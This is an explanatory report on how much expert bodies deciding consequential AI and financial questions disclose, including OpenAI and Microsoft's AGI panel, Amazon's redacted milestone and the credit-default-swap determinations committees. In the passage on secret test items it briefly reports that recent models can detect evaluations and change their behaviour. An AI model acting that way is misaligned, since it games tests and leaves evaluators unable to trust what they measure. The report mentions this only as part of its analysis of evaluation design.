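# Transparency rules for expert bodies that make consequential decisions about AI

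## What expert bodies decide about AI, and what they can disclose

Governments, companies and research institutions sometimes let a small group of experts make a decision about artificial intelligence (AI). Under a contract that OpenAI (2025) announced with its investor Microsoft, an independent panel was to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Under an executive order in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the US National Security Agency decides which AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that set out its position in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), is responsible for deciding whether the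 AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 earns a $1 million prize.

An expert body is a committee, panel, board or official review group that someone has chosen for its knowledge and asked to judge a question. A determination is a finding by such a body that changes someone's rights, money or freedom to act. Often a contract, law or policy names a trigger, the event or finding that sets off the consequence. Verification of AGI was a trigger of this kind. It would have ended an agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft, until a new deal in April 2026 cut the link between the payments and technical progress, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, noted. (There is no agreed test for AGI. A frontier model, the other term that needs a definition, is a general-purpose model at or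 near the highest capability of its time.)

Advice, by contrast, leaves the person who receives it free to do something else, but how free is a question of fact. The US Supreme Court considered that question in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a dispute about irrigation water. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had given another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, a "biological opinion" that the bureau's dams and canals on the Oregon–California border were likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish. The service said the bureau could avoid this by keeping two reservoirs above a minimum level. Irrigation districts and ranchers who wanted the water sued. The government replied that the opinion was only advisory and that the bureau had made the decision.

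The court disagreed. The bureau was technically free to ignore the opinion. But the opinion also served as a permit to harm some of the fish within set conditions, and anyone who knowingly harmed them outside those conditions risked a fine of up to $25,000 per violation and a year in prison. An agency that departed from an opinion also had to give its reasons on the record, and the government conceded that agencies very rarely departed from one. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, referred to the "virtually determinative effect" of these opinions. Under the court's test, an agency's action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the action fixes rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The court distinguished two earlier cases in which the President had received a census report with no direct consequences and a nonbinding list of military bases to close.

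The ruling is about US federal agencies and would not apply to a private panel. But the court's reasoning can be used to assess any advisory body on AI by asking what happens to someone who ignores its advice and how often anyone has done so. If nobody dares refuse the advice, the body is making determinations, even if its charter calls them something else.

### The items, the audiences and the timing

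A body could disclose ten things about itself and its work, some of which need defining. Criteria are the standard the body applies, in terms general enough for outsiders to predict its decisions. Test items are the specific questions, tasks or benchmarks it uses to check whether someone meets the criteria. For example, a driving examiner publishes the criteria but not the day's route. A declaration of interests is a member's statement of money, jobs, shares or ties that could bias their judgement. Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision because of such an interest. A statement of reasons is a published explanation of what the body decided, on what evidence and under which criteria.

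An expert body can disclose information to the parties (those whose rights or money are at stake), to a court or legislature that oversees it, or to the public.

| Item | Who might see it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence and mandate | The parties to a contract, a legislature, or everyone | Before the body starts work, with its decision, or never |
| Method of choosing members | The parties, who may have a say in it; a legislature; the public | Before the appointments |
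| Members' names | The parties, who need them in order to object; the public | On appointment, with the decision, or after members leave |
| Declarations of interests | The parties; an overseeing court or legislature; the public | Before work begins, with updates when a new tie arises |
| Criteria | Anyone whom a decision could affect; the public | Before anyone brings a case |
| Test items | Vetted outside testers; later the public | After the items go out of use |
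| Evidence | The parties; a court, under seal; the public, with redactions | Before the decision, so that the parties can answer it, or with it |
| Discussion | Members only; a court or the public later | Live, weeks later as minutes, or decades later as a full record |
| Votes | The parties; the public, as a tally or name by name | With the decision or after a delay |
| Reasons | The parties; a reviewing court; the public, in full or in summary | With the decision, or a summary then and the full text later |

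Companies that want a technical dispute settled quietly can write expert determination into their contracts. Under the rules of WIPO (2021), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the expert must tell the parties before accepting the job about anything that could raise justifiable doubt about the expert's independence, and must report anything new that arises later. A party then has seven days to object. The expert must give the parties a signed, written decision with reasons, which binds both sides unless they have agreed otherwise. Everyone involved must keep the proceeding confidential, "including its existence", except in legal proceedings about the determination or where the law requires disclosure.

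A WIPO expert gives the losing party reasons that the public cannot read, whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute publishes its criteria but gives no explanation to people whose solutions it evaluates. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years, win general acceptance among mathematicians and answer the question in the official description of the problem. It also lists evidence of acceptance that the institute may consider, such as journal articles, conferences and awards. The institute's *Who's Who* names its directors and scientific advisers. But the deliberations, and any advice that the institute takes, stay private for fifty years unless the directors and the advisory board both agree to release them.

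Disclosure can also be partial, restricted or delayed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels for research on AI safety: full publication, publication without the dangerous details, access for vetted outsiders on agreed terms, and delayed disclosure, which is publication after a fixed period or event, when the reason for secrecy has weakened. At the delayed level, researchers would announce immediately that they are withholding something and why. A committee would approve each restriction, and its members would sign a public log listing the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld and a review date. There is no record yet of how the proposal works in practice.

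### Arguments for disclosure

People who want expert bodies to disclose more make several claims for it, and evidence could count for or against each one.

If disclosure exposes conflicts of interest, outsiders who read published declarations should find ties that the body missed or accepted too easily, and recusals should become more common once a body starts publishing. Both effects depend on the declarations reaching someone with a reason to object, such as a party to a WIPO dispute, and a general reader of a website may not have one.

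A body that has published its criteria in advance cannot quietly change them to suit the result it wants. Navaie makes the same case for researchers, who would register their hypotheses and analysis plans before releasing results. When Google DeepMind (2025) had a model attempt the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest's coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students, which left little room for a standard made to fit the model. To test the claim, one would compare the criteria in force before a case with those that the body actually applied, and count the unexplained changes that favoured one side. (For bodies that publish nothing, somebody would have to get into the files.)

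Published criteria and reasons for past decisions also let affected parties predict a body's decisions, and forecasters who have them should be more accurate than those who don't. The Clay rules require a solution to have been in print for two years, so the institute cannot award a prize for the Riemann proof before late November 2028 unless it changes its rules. The rules support few other predictions because the institute keeps the "sole discretion" to decide what counts as general acceptance.

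Outsiders can correct errors only in what they can see. If disclosure helps correct errors, open bodies should amend more of their determinations after an outsider's objection than comparable closed bodies do after a party's objection. WIPO's rules let a party request correction of clerical, typographical and computational errors within 30 days, but a scientific mistake by the expert is harder to catch when so few people will read the decision.

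Disclosing reasons may also help people accept decisions that go against them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies political theory to AI governance and treats a decision as legitimate only if the people it binds have access to the reasons for it. This is a claim about what authority requires, so no survey could refute it. A separate, empirical claim is that people who lose will comply more readily, or sue less, once they have read the reasons. That could be false even if Rost is right about legitimacy, since reasons also give the loser something to attack. Disclosure alone also doesn't provide everything that accountability needs. It supplies information about what someone did, but Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, says accountability also needs a forum that can demand a justification and consequences that the forum can impose.

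### Arguments for confidentiality

The arguments for secrecy are testable too, and most of them concern one or two of the ten items.

Members whose names are public may face lobbying before a decision and harassment after it. If so, named members should report more approaches and threats than unnamed members who do similar work. Bodies can also limit lobbying without hiding names. WIPO's parties know who the expert is but by default may not discuss the case with the expert privately, and the Clay Institute turns down all "invitations, requests or demands" to recognise a solution. Navaie argues that naming helps because people who must sign a decision will reason more carefully and because a challenger needs somebody to answer the challenge.

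Closed deliberation means discussion in private, whether or not the members and the outcome are public. It is supposed to keep members candid by letting them raise half-formed doubts, admit ignorance and change their minds. If so, once a body starts to publish its discussions, members will disagree less openly and read out more prepared statements. The effect presumably depends on how long publication is delayed, because a record that opens after fifty years, as the Clay Institute's may, can embarrass few people who are still working.

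Keeping test items secret stops developers from training a model on the answers. To check how much this matters, a body could release half of its items, withhold an equally difficult half, and later compare the scores. The argument for secret items gives no reason to hide the criteria. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Keeping items secret doesn't solve this problem, and in Rost's view disclosure doesn't either.

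Confidentiality also protects security details from attackers and trade secrets from competitors. Evidence that it is needed would be harm traced to a detail that a body released. Navaie points out that drug companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but keep their synthesis routes secret, so a company can disclose the evidence for a safety claim without revealing how it makes the product. But trade secrecy can harm the people affected by a decision. Rost describes COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it in sentencing, with written warnings and not as the deciding factor, although the court could not verify the company's method and defendants cannot inspect it.

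A determination with billions of dollars at stake can move share prices, and so can a draft or a rumour of one. Unusual trading just before an announcement would suggest that drafts or rumours are having this effect. This is a reason why a body should tell everyone at the same moment, but it doesn't justify secrecy after that.

Requiring less disclosure may also make recruitment easier, since some experts might decline to serve if they had to publish their shareholdings or put their names to an unpopular finding. A body could test this by recording how many people turn down its invitations, and why, before and after it changes its rules. In AI, making recruitment easier in this way is at odds with disclosing conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

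### An invented example

Since these arguments apply to different items, a body can be open about one item and closed about another, and its transparency should be judged item by item. For example, a harbour might let an AI system steer cargo ships to the quay only after a panel of five finds the system safe. The panel publishes its members' names and shareholdings and, a year ahead, its criterion of no more than one dangerous order in 10,000 simulated dockings. It keeps the simulations secret, meets in private and gives its reasons only to the developer. A second harbour streams its panel's meetings and posts every simulation online after the vote, but never publishes the members' shareholdings. A pilots' union that suspects a panel member of holding stock in the developer can look this up only at the first harbour, while an engineer who thinks the test was too easy can rerun it only at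 the second.

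## The panel that was to verify OpenAI's claim of AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed the existence and mandate of their AGI panel in a single sentence. They disclosed none of the other nine items that an expert body can disclose. By then, AGI had marked a boundary in the two companies' dealings for six years, and they had reportedly moved that boundary at least once without telling the public.

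### From "pre-AGI" technology to a $100 billion test

When OpenAI announced a Microsoft investment in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison, who collected the public wording of the clause over the years, points out that such a contract needs a fairly concrete way to tell when AGI has arrived. The only public definition was in the OpenAI Charter, an April 2018 statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

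The definition is clear enough for a mission statement, but it would be hard to apply in a dispute over money. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. A system that outperformed accountants and programmers but could not do manual work might qualify by wages but not by hours. The definition also leaves open whether the system must already be doing the work or only be capable of it.

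A lot depended on these questions, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The clause that ended those rights was also rather vague, and only OpenAI could invoke it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board sending investors a cheque for their capped return and saying goodbye. The investors would have no legal recourse, having agreed to these terms.

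Microsoft had good reason to want a stricter test, and it seems to have got one in 2023. In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

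This test and the Charter's definition can easily give different answers. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that can't do most jobs. Or it might build a system that outperforms people at most work but earns very little because competitors with similar systems force prices down. The profit test did protect Microsoft, since OpenAI could not cut it off before having systems that could pay it in full. But the test was less objective than its dollar figure suggests, because it was reportedly whether the systems *could* generate the profits. Somebody would have had to make a forecast, and the reported passage gives no indication of who.

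The companies added the panel in October 2025. They said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment by Amazon, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. The October announcement had not given the definition, so the public could not tell whether the panel was supposed to apply the Charter's definition, the $100 billion test or something else.

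Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI was still making the payments that a positive finding would have ended, so the panel had evidently not verified AGI by then.

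### What a finding would have changed

The table compares the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025 with those it announced in April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
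| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's models to developers | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Any, though products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |

If the panel had confirmed OpenAI's claim of AGI in 2026, Microsoft would have lost less than it would have from a declaration under the original clause. It would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning them. It would have lost its rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, and to models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. These research rights were due to expire after 2030 anyway, so Microsoft would have lost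 nearly five years of them if the panel had confirmed the claim early in 2026, but almost nothing if it had done so late in 2030.

The revenue share mattered more, because in October the only announced end to it was a finding by the panel that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's two announcements do not give the percentage. Suppose it was 10% and OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year (both figures are invented). Microsoft would then receive $5 billion for each year without that finding. Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, so if OpenAI kept the $5 billion, Microsoft's stake in that money would be about $1.35 billion. Microsoft would therefore be about $3.65 billion a year better off without the finding, before tax and any effect on the share price.

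OpenAI and its other shareholders had the opposite interest. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article on the October deal, describes OpenAI's incentive to announce AGI as early as possible and Microsoft's incentive to make that harder. Rival cloud companies also stood to gain if the panel confirmed AGI, since they could then offer OpenAI's models to developers. Even Microsoft could have gained something, because the October terms limited the computing power it could use to develop its own AGI with OpenAI's technology, and that limit apparently applied only until somebody declared AGI.

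OpenAI's announcement worded the AGI condition in three ways. Exclusivity lasted "until AGI", the revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI, and the computing limits applied before AGI was "declared". The announcement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft would have kept its exclusive rights if OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had then spent a year deliberating. The contract may be more precise.

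OpenAI's April announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research methods. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect because of the new payment terms, which do settle the revenue share. But if the October term on research methods is still in force after the amendment, a panel could still be asked to decide whether Microsoft loses those rights before the end of 2030. That possibility became less hypothetical in September 2026, when people publicly stated that AGI had arrived.

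### What OpenAI and Microsoft left out

The October announcement does not say who would sit on the panel, how many members it would have or who would choose them. It calls the panel independent but does not explain what ties would disqualify someone. It gives no criteria for the panel's decision and does not say whether members could test unreleased models themselves or would have to rely on evidence from OpenAI. It also does not specify the standard of proof, whether the panel would give reasons or whether the losing company could appeal.

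Any of these could have decided a case. Suppose each company picked two members and the four picked a chair. With the companies' interests so opposed, the chair might well have the deciding vote, and the method of choosing the chair would then matter more than the definition of AGI. Or suppose the members thought it 60% likely that a model met the definition. They would accept the claim if the contract required only that it be more likely true than not, but reject it if the contract required clear and convincing proof.

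A deadline would also have mattered. OpenAI had to keep paying Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so during any delay Microsoft would have benefited as much as from a refusal. But if OpenAI could declare AGI again soon after a refusal, it could keep trying until a panel agreed.

The announced process started with OpenAI declaring AGI, so OpenAI could choose when to make the claim and perhaps which model to make it about. The companies announced no way for Microsoft, a regulator or anyone else to ask the panel whether AGI already existed.

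Some of this could become public if OpenAI sells shares on the stock market. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for a US listing, and had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company has to publish its S-1 before it can list, and normally has to describe its material contracts and file copies, though it can redact parts of the contracts.

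### Whether a private contract justified the secrecy

Critics argue that billions of dollars depended on the meaning of "AGI", a term with no agreed definition, and that only the two companies with money at stake knew how the panel would interpret it. They add that nobody else could check the panel's members for conflicts of interest or notice if the companies changed the standard to suit a deal.

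The best argument for not naming the panel's members publicly is that only OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know who they were. The contract was private, both companies had excellent lawyers, and either could have refused terms it thought unfair. Because they wanted opposite answers, each had a strong motive to investigate the members and object to biased ones. Companies often settle technical disputes in private, for example under WIPO's rules. Naming the members early would also have exposed them to pressure, possibly for years, over a case that might never come.

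There was a good argument for keeping the members' names secret. Investors, journalists and recruiters would have had reasons to approach them, and some members might have received attractive job offers from one side or the other. The companies could have avoided most of this by appointing the panel only after OpenAI declared AGI and naming its members when the decision was published. But outsiders could not then have objected to a member beforehand. Microsoft could be relied on to object to a member who held OpenAI shares, but neither company had much reason to object to one whose investments across the AI industry would rise if the panel announced AGI.

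The reply is weaker for the criteria and the method of selection, since publishing them exposes no one to lobbying or harassment. There could be a commercial reason to hide the criteria, because cloud customers might use a published threshold to estimate how soon Azure would lose its exclusive rights, and some would put off signing contracts. But private contracts between sophisticated firms do not generally need secret rules. The committees that decide whether a borrower has defaulted, and so whether certain financial contracts pay out, work under published rules.

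The companies also may not have bargained as equals. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its corporate restructuring, and according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, it would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not converted to a for-profit by New Year's Eve. Microsoft won several concessions. A deal made under this pressure can still be binding and sensible for both sides, but it is weaker evidence that the panel's rules were fair.

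The contract also affected people who had not signed it. OpenAI's investors had an interest in when the revenue share would end, and those who had put in billions could ask to see the terms. At least some had received the documents with the $100 billion test before the public heard of it. Ordinary Microsoft shareholders had the same kind of interest but much less power to ask. They could not value the clause themselves, so the reply that both firms had good lawyers is reassuring only if they trust Microsoft's management to have valued it correctly.

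OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and California's Attorney General supervises the nonprofit's charitable assets in the state. The day before the Microsoft announcement, OpenAI signed the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for the restructuring. OpenAI's for-profit company must publish the Charter, including its definition of AGI, and report publicly on progress towards the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the for-profit's mission, a material cut in its own powers over the for-profit, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

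A declaration of AGI is not on that list, and the memorandum does not mention the panel. OpenAI would therefore have had to warn the Attorney General about moving its offices to Nevada, but not about declaring AGI, the technology the nonprofit exists to oversee. The memorandum does provide for regular meetings with the nonprofit's directors and the company's senior staff, where the Attorney General could have asked about it. It is more worrying that the contract and the Charter may have used different tests for AGI. If so, OpenAI could have built AGI by its public definition while correctly telling Microsoft that, under the contract, it had not.

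It counts in favour of the reply that the panel would have had authority over royalties, not safety. A secret panel with authority over releases would have been much harder to defend. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, whether or not anyone has found the model to be AGI. On questions of safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.

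But the public would probably have taken the panel's finding for more than a ruling on royalties. A headline that independent experts had verified AGI could have moved share prices and prompted new laws, whatever the experts had tested. If they had applied the $100 billion test, they would have been confirming a forecast of profits. To understand the finding, people would have needed the criteria and at least a summary of the reasons, but not the members' names in advance, the details of unreleased models or a record of the discussion. The private-contract argument therefore justifies keeping much about the panel secret, but not its definition of AGI.

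### Amazon's redacted trigger

Similar secrecy surrounded Amazon's investment in OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion, followed by another $35 billion in the coming months "when certain conditions are met". Under the terms summarised in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

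Amazon also filed a redacted copy of the contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), which shows the size of the commitment ($34,999,999,447.98) but not what OpenAI had to achieve to collect it. Before any listing, Amazon would have five business days to buy all the remaining shares after receiving a "Mandatory Funding Notice". But Amazon removed the definition of the event that would trigger this notice, as GeekWire reported. Other redactions cover the events that could end the commitment, what would count as a material breach, and some conditions for the purchase.

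According to a notice at the top of the contract, Amazon left out the redacted information because it was "not material" and of a type the company treats as private. That is an odd description of an event that could cost Amazon $35 billion within a week. Amazon could argue that its shareholders knew the amount, the deadline and the other trigger, and that it might choose to pay at any time. That is a fair argument about the money, but shareholders still had no way to estimate how likely Amazon was to be forced to pay.

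Speculation that the milestone was AGI began before the companies signed. The original report, The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, cited people familiar with the negotiations. The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) made clear that the terms could still change. After the signing, The Verge and others suggested that the redacted milestone might be AGI.

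Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that day, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but Altman ruled out only deals that would stop at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's would have. His statement is compatible with the speculated payment, which would start at AGI.

Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026 still referred only to "specified milestones", as quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). In a filing on 31 July, Amazon disclosed that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Information noted that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon had not said why it made the remaining investment.

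Amazon's second-quarter payment was probably voluntary, because it covered only part of the remaining shares. Under the contract, Amazon could choose to buy any portion of them, but a funding notice would have required it to buy them all. This inference is not certain, because Amazon redacted the words that follow the obligation to buy everything, and the contract allows a partial purchase if the law prevents a full one. OpenAI's confidential S-1 in June would not have been enough to force the purchase either. Under the listing trigger, Amazon did not have to pay until five business days after OpenAI filed an S-1 publicly, or four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of the listing, whichever was later.

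The Financial Times reported on 1 August that neither trigger had occurred, according to 张's Chinese-language article *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The article describes the triggers as a public listing or a major technological breakthrough in AI. That is close to the original report about AGI, but it still isn't the wording of the contract. People familiar with the matter said that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership, and the new terms allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI. If this is right, the renegotiation that removed AGI from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also led Amazon to invest without waiting for its secret milestone.

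## The committees that decide whether a borrower has defaulted

A credit default swap is a contract in which a buyer pays a seller a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a named borrower, such as a company or government, defaults. The buyer does not have to own any of the borrower's debt, so it can use the swap either to insure bonds or to bet against the borrower.

Since 2009, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided whether a borrower has defaulted for the purposes of credit default swaps. Their members are banks and investment firms that trade these swaps. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, publishes the definitions of a "credit event", which include bankruptcy, failure to pay and some kinds of debt restructuring. Swaps that use these definitions also accept the committees' decisions about them, so one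 vote can trigger thousands of contracts.

Suppose a pension fund has bought $10 million of protection and a hedge fund has sold it. A clearing house often stands between them, acting as the seller to the pension fund and the buyer from the hedge fund, so that neither is exposed to the other going bust. If the pension fund could prove a default to one arbitrator while the hedge fund persuaded another that there had been none, the clearing house would owe the pension fund money that it couldn't collect from the hedge fund. In *Strengthening DC Governance*, ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), wrote that clearing these swaps would be impossible without a single decision for the whole industry. The two funds may have no connection to the committee, but if it votes that the borrower has defaulted and the borrower's bonds turn out to be worth 40 cents on the dollar, the hedge fund loses $6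 million and the pension fund gains it.

### From a question to a payout

Any party to a relevant swap, or a clearing house with open trades, can ask a committee for a decision. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), a question about a credit event must come with evidence from public sources. At least one voting member must agree to take the question up, or two if the person asking wants to stay anonymous. If too few agree within about two business days, the question fails and the committee's secretary publishes the rejection. A clearing house doesn't need this agreement when it asks openly about a borrower whose swaps it clears.

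There are five committees, one for each region of the world, and the rules provide for 15 voting firms on each. Each firm picks someone to vote for it. Eight of the firms are the dealers (banks that trade swaps with clients) with the highest trading volume worldwide, two are the next-largest dealers in the region, and five are investors. The secretary chooses most new investors by lot from a pool of eligible firms.

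The committees are currently smaller than this. The latest membership took effect on 29 April 2026, according to *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* from DC Administration Services, the company that acts as secretary. The members are seven global dealers, three investors (Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO) and one regional dealer, Mizuho, which sits in every region except Australia–New Zealand. So 11 firms vote in four regions and ten in the fifth.

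The committee normally has to vote by the end of the second business day after it first discusses the question. Either answer needs at least 80% of the votes cast, which means 12 votes on a full committee of 15, or nine if all 11 current members vote.

If neither answer gets 80% of the vote, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who are senior lawyers or people with long experience in finance. They come from a published pool that excludes anyone who worked for a member firm in the three years before nomination. Advocates for each side argue in writing and sometimes in person. The reviewers choose between the two positions by majority vote, normally within 12 business days of the referral. The committee must accept their choice.

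If the committee decides that the borrower has defaulted, it usually arranges an auction to establish what the borrower's debt is worth. It must hold one if at least 300 of the relevant swaps are outstanding and at least five of the dealers on the committee are parties to them. The auction normally takes place about a month after the committee receives the question. Every seller of a swap then pays the difference between the debt's face value and the auction price.

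### Greece in 2012

In early 2012 Greece was preparing to replace about €200 billion of privately held bonds with new ones with less than half the face value. European officials wanted the exchange to be voluntary, partly to avoid triggering the swaps. Investors who had bought protection feared they would lose money on their bonds and receive nothing from their swaps.

Two events in February made a payout look more likely. The European Central Bank exchanged its Greek bonds for new ones that would escape the losses, and the Greek parliament passed a law that let a large majority of bondholders force the rest to accept the deal. The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was then asked whether the central bank's special treatment had pushed other bondholders back in the queue for repayment in a way that counted as a restructuring, and whether Greece and its private bondholders had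 already made an agreement that counted as one.

On 1 March the committee unanimously answered no to both questions. Under ISDA's definition, a restructuring had to bind all holders of the debt, and Greece had not yet forced anyone to accept its offer. Critics instead saw the decision as evidence that swaps on government debt were worthless, or that the banks on the committee were protecting themselves.

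On 9 March Greece announced that holders of about 86% of the bonds governed by Greek law had accepted and that it would use the new law to bind the others. The committee met that day and voted unanimously that this was a restructuring credit event. The auction on 19 March set a price of 21.5 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed 78.5 cents for each dollar of protection. After offsetting trades cancelled out, about $3.2 billion of protection remained, and the sellers paid roughly $2.5 billion.

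The committee gave opposite answers eight days apart, and anyone who had the definition could see what had changed. This is the benefit that supporters of published criteria claim for them. Publication also made the committee's "no" on 1 March easier to defend, since critics could check it against a text that ISDA had written years earlier.

The auction revealed a problem with the contracts that the committee could not fix, however well it interpreted the definition. By 19 March, Greece had already exchanged most of the old bonds, so the auction price came mainly from the new ones. That price happened to be close to what bondholders had left after their losses, but it could have been much higher, leaving buyers of protection with too little. In 2014 ISDA changed its definitions so that buyers of protection on government debt could deliver the whole package received in such an exchange.

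Companies' debt can cause the same trouble. In April 2026, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, which now oversees the committees, discussed extending the 2014 solution to European companies after a case about the packaging company Ardagh (minutes, 2026). One member thought the swaps had worked as intended in the end, but with "substantial complexity and uncertainty". In July, the Governance Committee asked a technical group to consider the change (*Resolutions in Lieu of Meeting*, 2026).

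### What outsiders can see

The committees publish far more than OpenAI and Microsoft did about their AGI panel.

| Item | What anyone can see | What the rules leave private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | The firms with seats | The people who vote for them |
| Question | Its subject, the evidence and the asker's name, unless the asker chose anonymity | Which firms agreed to take it up |
| Interests | Minimum standards for the firms' conflict policies | The policies themselves and the firms' holdings |
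| Votes | Each firm's vote, if binding | Trial votes |
| Discussion | A short statement of the issues, the outcome and the next steps | What each member said |
| External review | The written arguments, each reviewer's vote and the reasons, including any dissent | The reviewers' declarations of interests, which go to the committee |

The votes are easy to read. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2020), on a rule change, lists each firm's answer for each region. The committees' statements after meetings date from August 2012, five months after the Greek decisions, according to the history of rule changes in their *DC Rules*.

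Deliberations are confidential while they are under way, when a leak could move prices, and members may not discuss a case with each other outside meetings during that time. Once the secretary publishes the vote, the duty of confidentiality ends and any member may describe the deliberation. Regulators can ask for information about it at any time.

A more surprising gap is that a voting firm may ask a question anonymously, so outsiders may not know that it asked the question it is voting on. The firm's own agreement also counts as one of the two that the question needs.

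The public sees the committee's votes more often than its reasons. When the members fail to agree and outside reviewers decide the case, the secretary must publish the reviewers' reasoning within five hours of receiving it. When the committee itself agrees, the statement after the meeting must describe the issues and the result, but it need not explain how the committee reached that result.

### Members with money on the outcome

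The main criticism of the committees is that their members can gain or lose from their own decisions. IFR's *CDS panel set to add independent committee* noted that the members are among the largest firms trading credit default swaps. A bank that has sold a lot of protection on a borrower will lose money if the committee finds a default, but it can still vote.

The rules require every committee member to vote, whatever it owns, unless it or a company in its group is the borrower in question, in which case it may abstain. This is the opposite of recusal, but it has a practical reason, since a committee of active traders might have hardly anyone left if every firm with an interest withdrew.

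An ISDA spokesman gave an early reply to the criticism in GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, pointing out that votes were public and that a credit event needed 12 votes out of 15. ISDA had no explicit language on conflicts of interest at the time.

Since January 2016, every member firm has needed a written policy for managing conflicts of interest, and people who trade or sell credit products generally may not cast the firm's vote. The voters, who are often lawyers or compliance staff, must base their decisions on a reasonable analysis of the evidence. But they may know what their firm stands to gain, and they may discuss the case with its traders.

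Public votes also don't reveal conflicts of interest on their own. An outsider can see that a bank voted no, but not whether it had sold protection on the borrower. To check for bias, someone would have to match years of votes with the firms' holdings at the time. Regulators with the trading records could do this, but a pension fund that lost money on a decision could not.

The 80% threshold is a better protection because a few firms with large holdings cannot force an answer through. The most they can do is send the question to outsiders, which takes three of the 11 voters. But the threshold doesn't help if nearly all the members have the same interest. Eight of the current 11 are dealers, and they need only one investor's vote to reach the required nine.

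Even that protection could disappear when dealer seats are empty, because the secretary must then remove one investor at random for every two missing dealers. Two of the ten dealer seats are empty in most regions, so the wording seems to require removing one of the three investors from each case. That would leave eight dealers among ten voters, exactly the 80% they need to decide alone. The secretary may apply the rule differently, since another rule normally requires three investors to be present before a committee can begin. Still, a safeguard designed for 15 members can weaken when some seats are empty.

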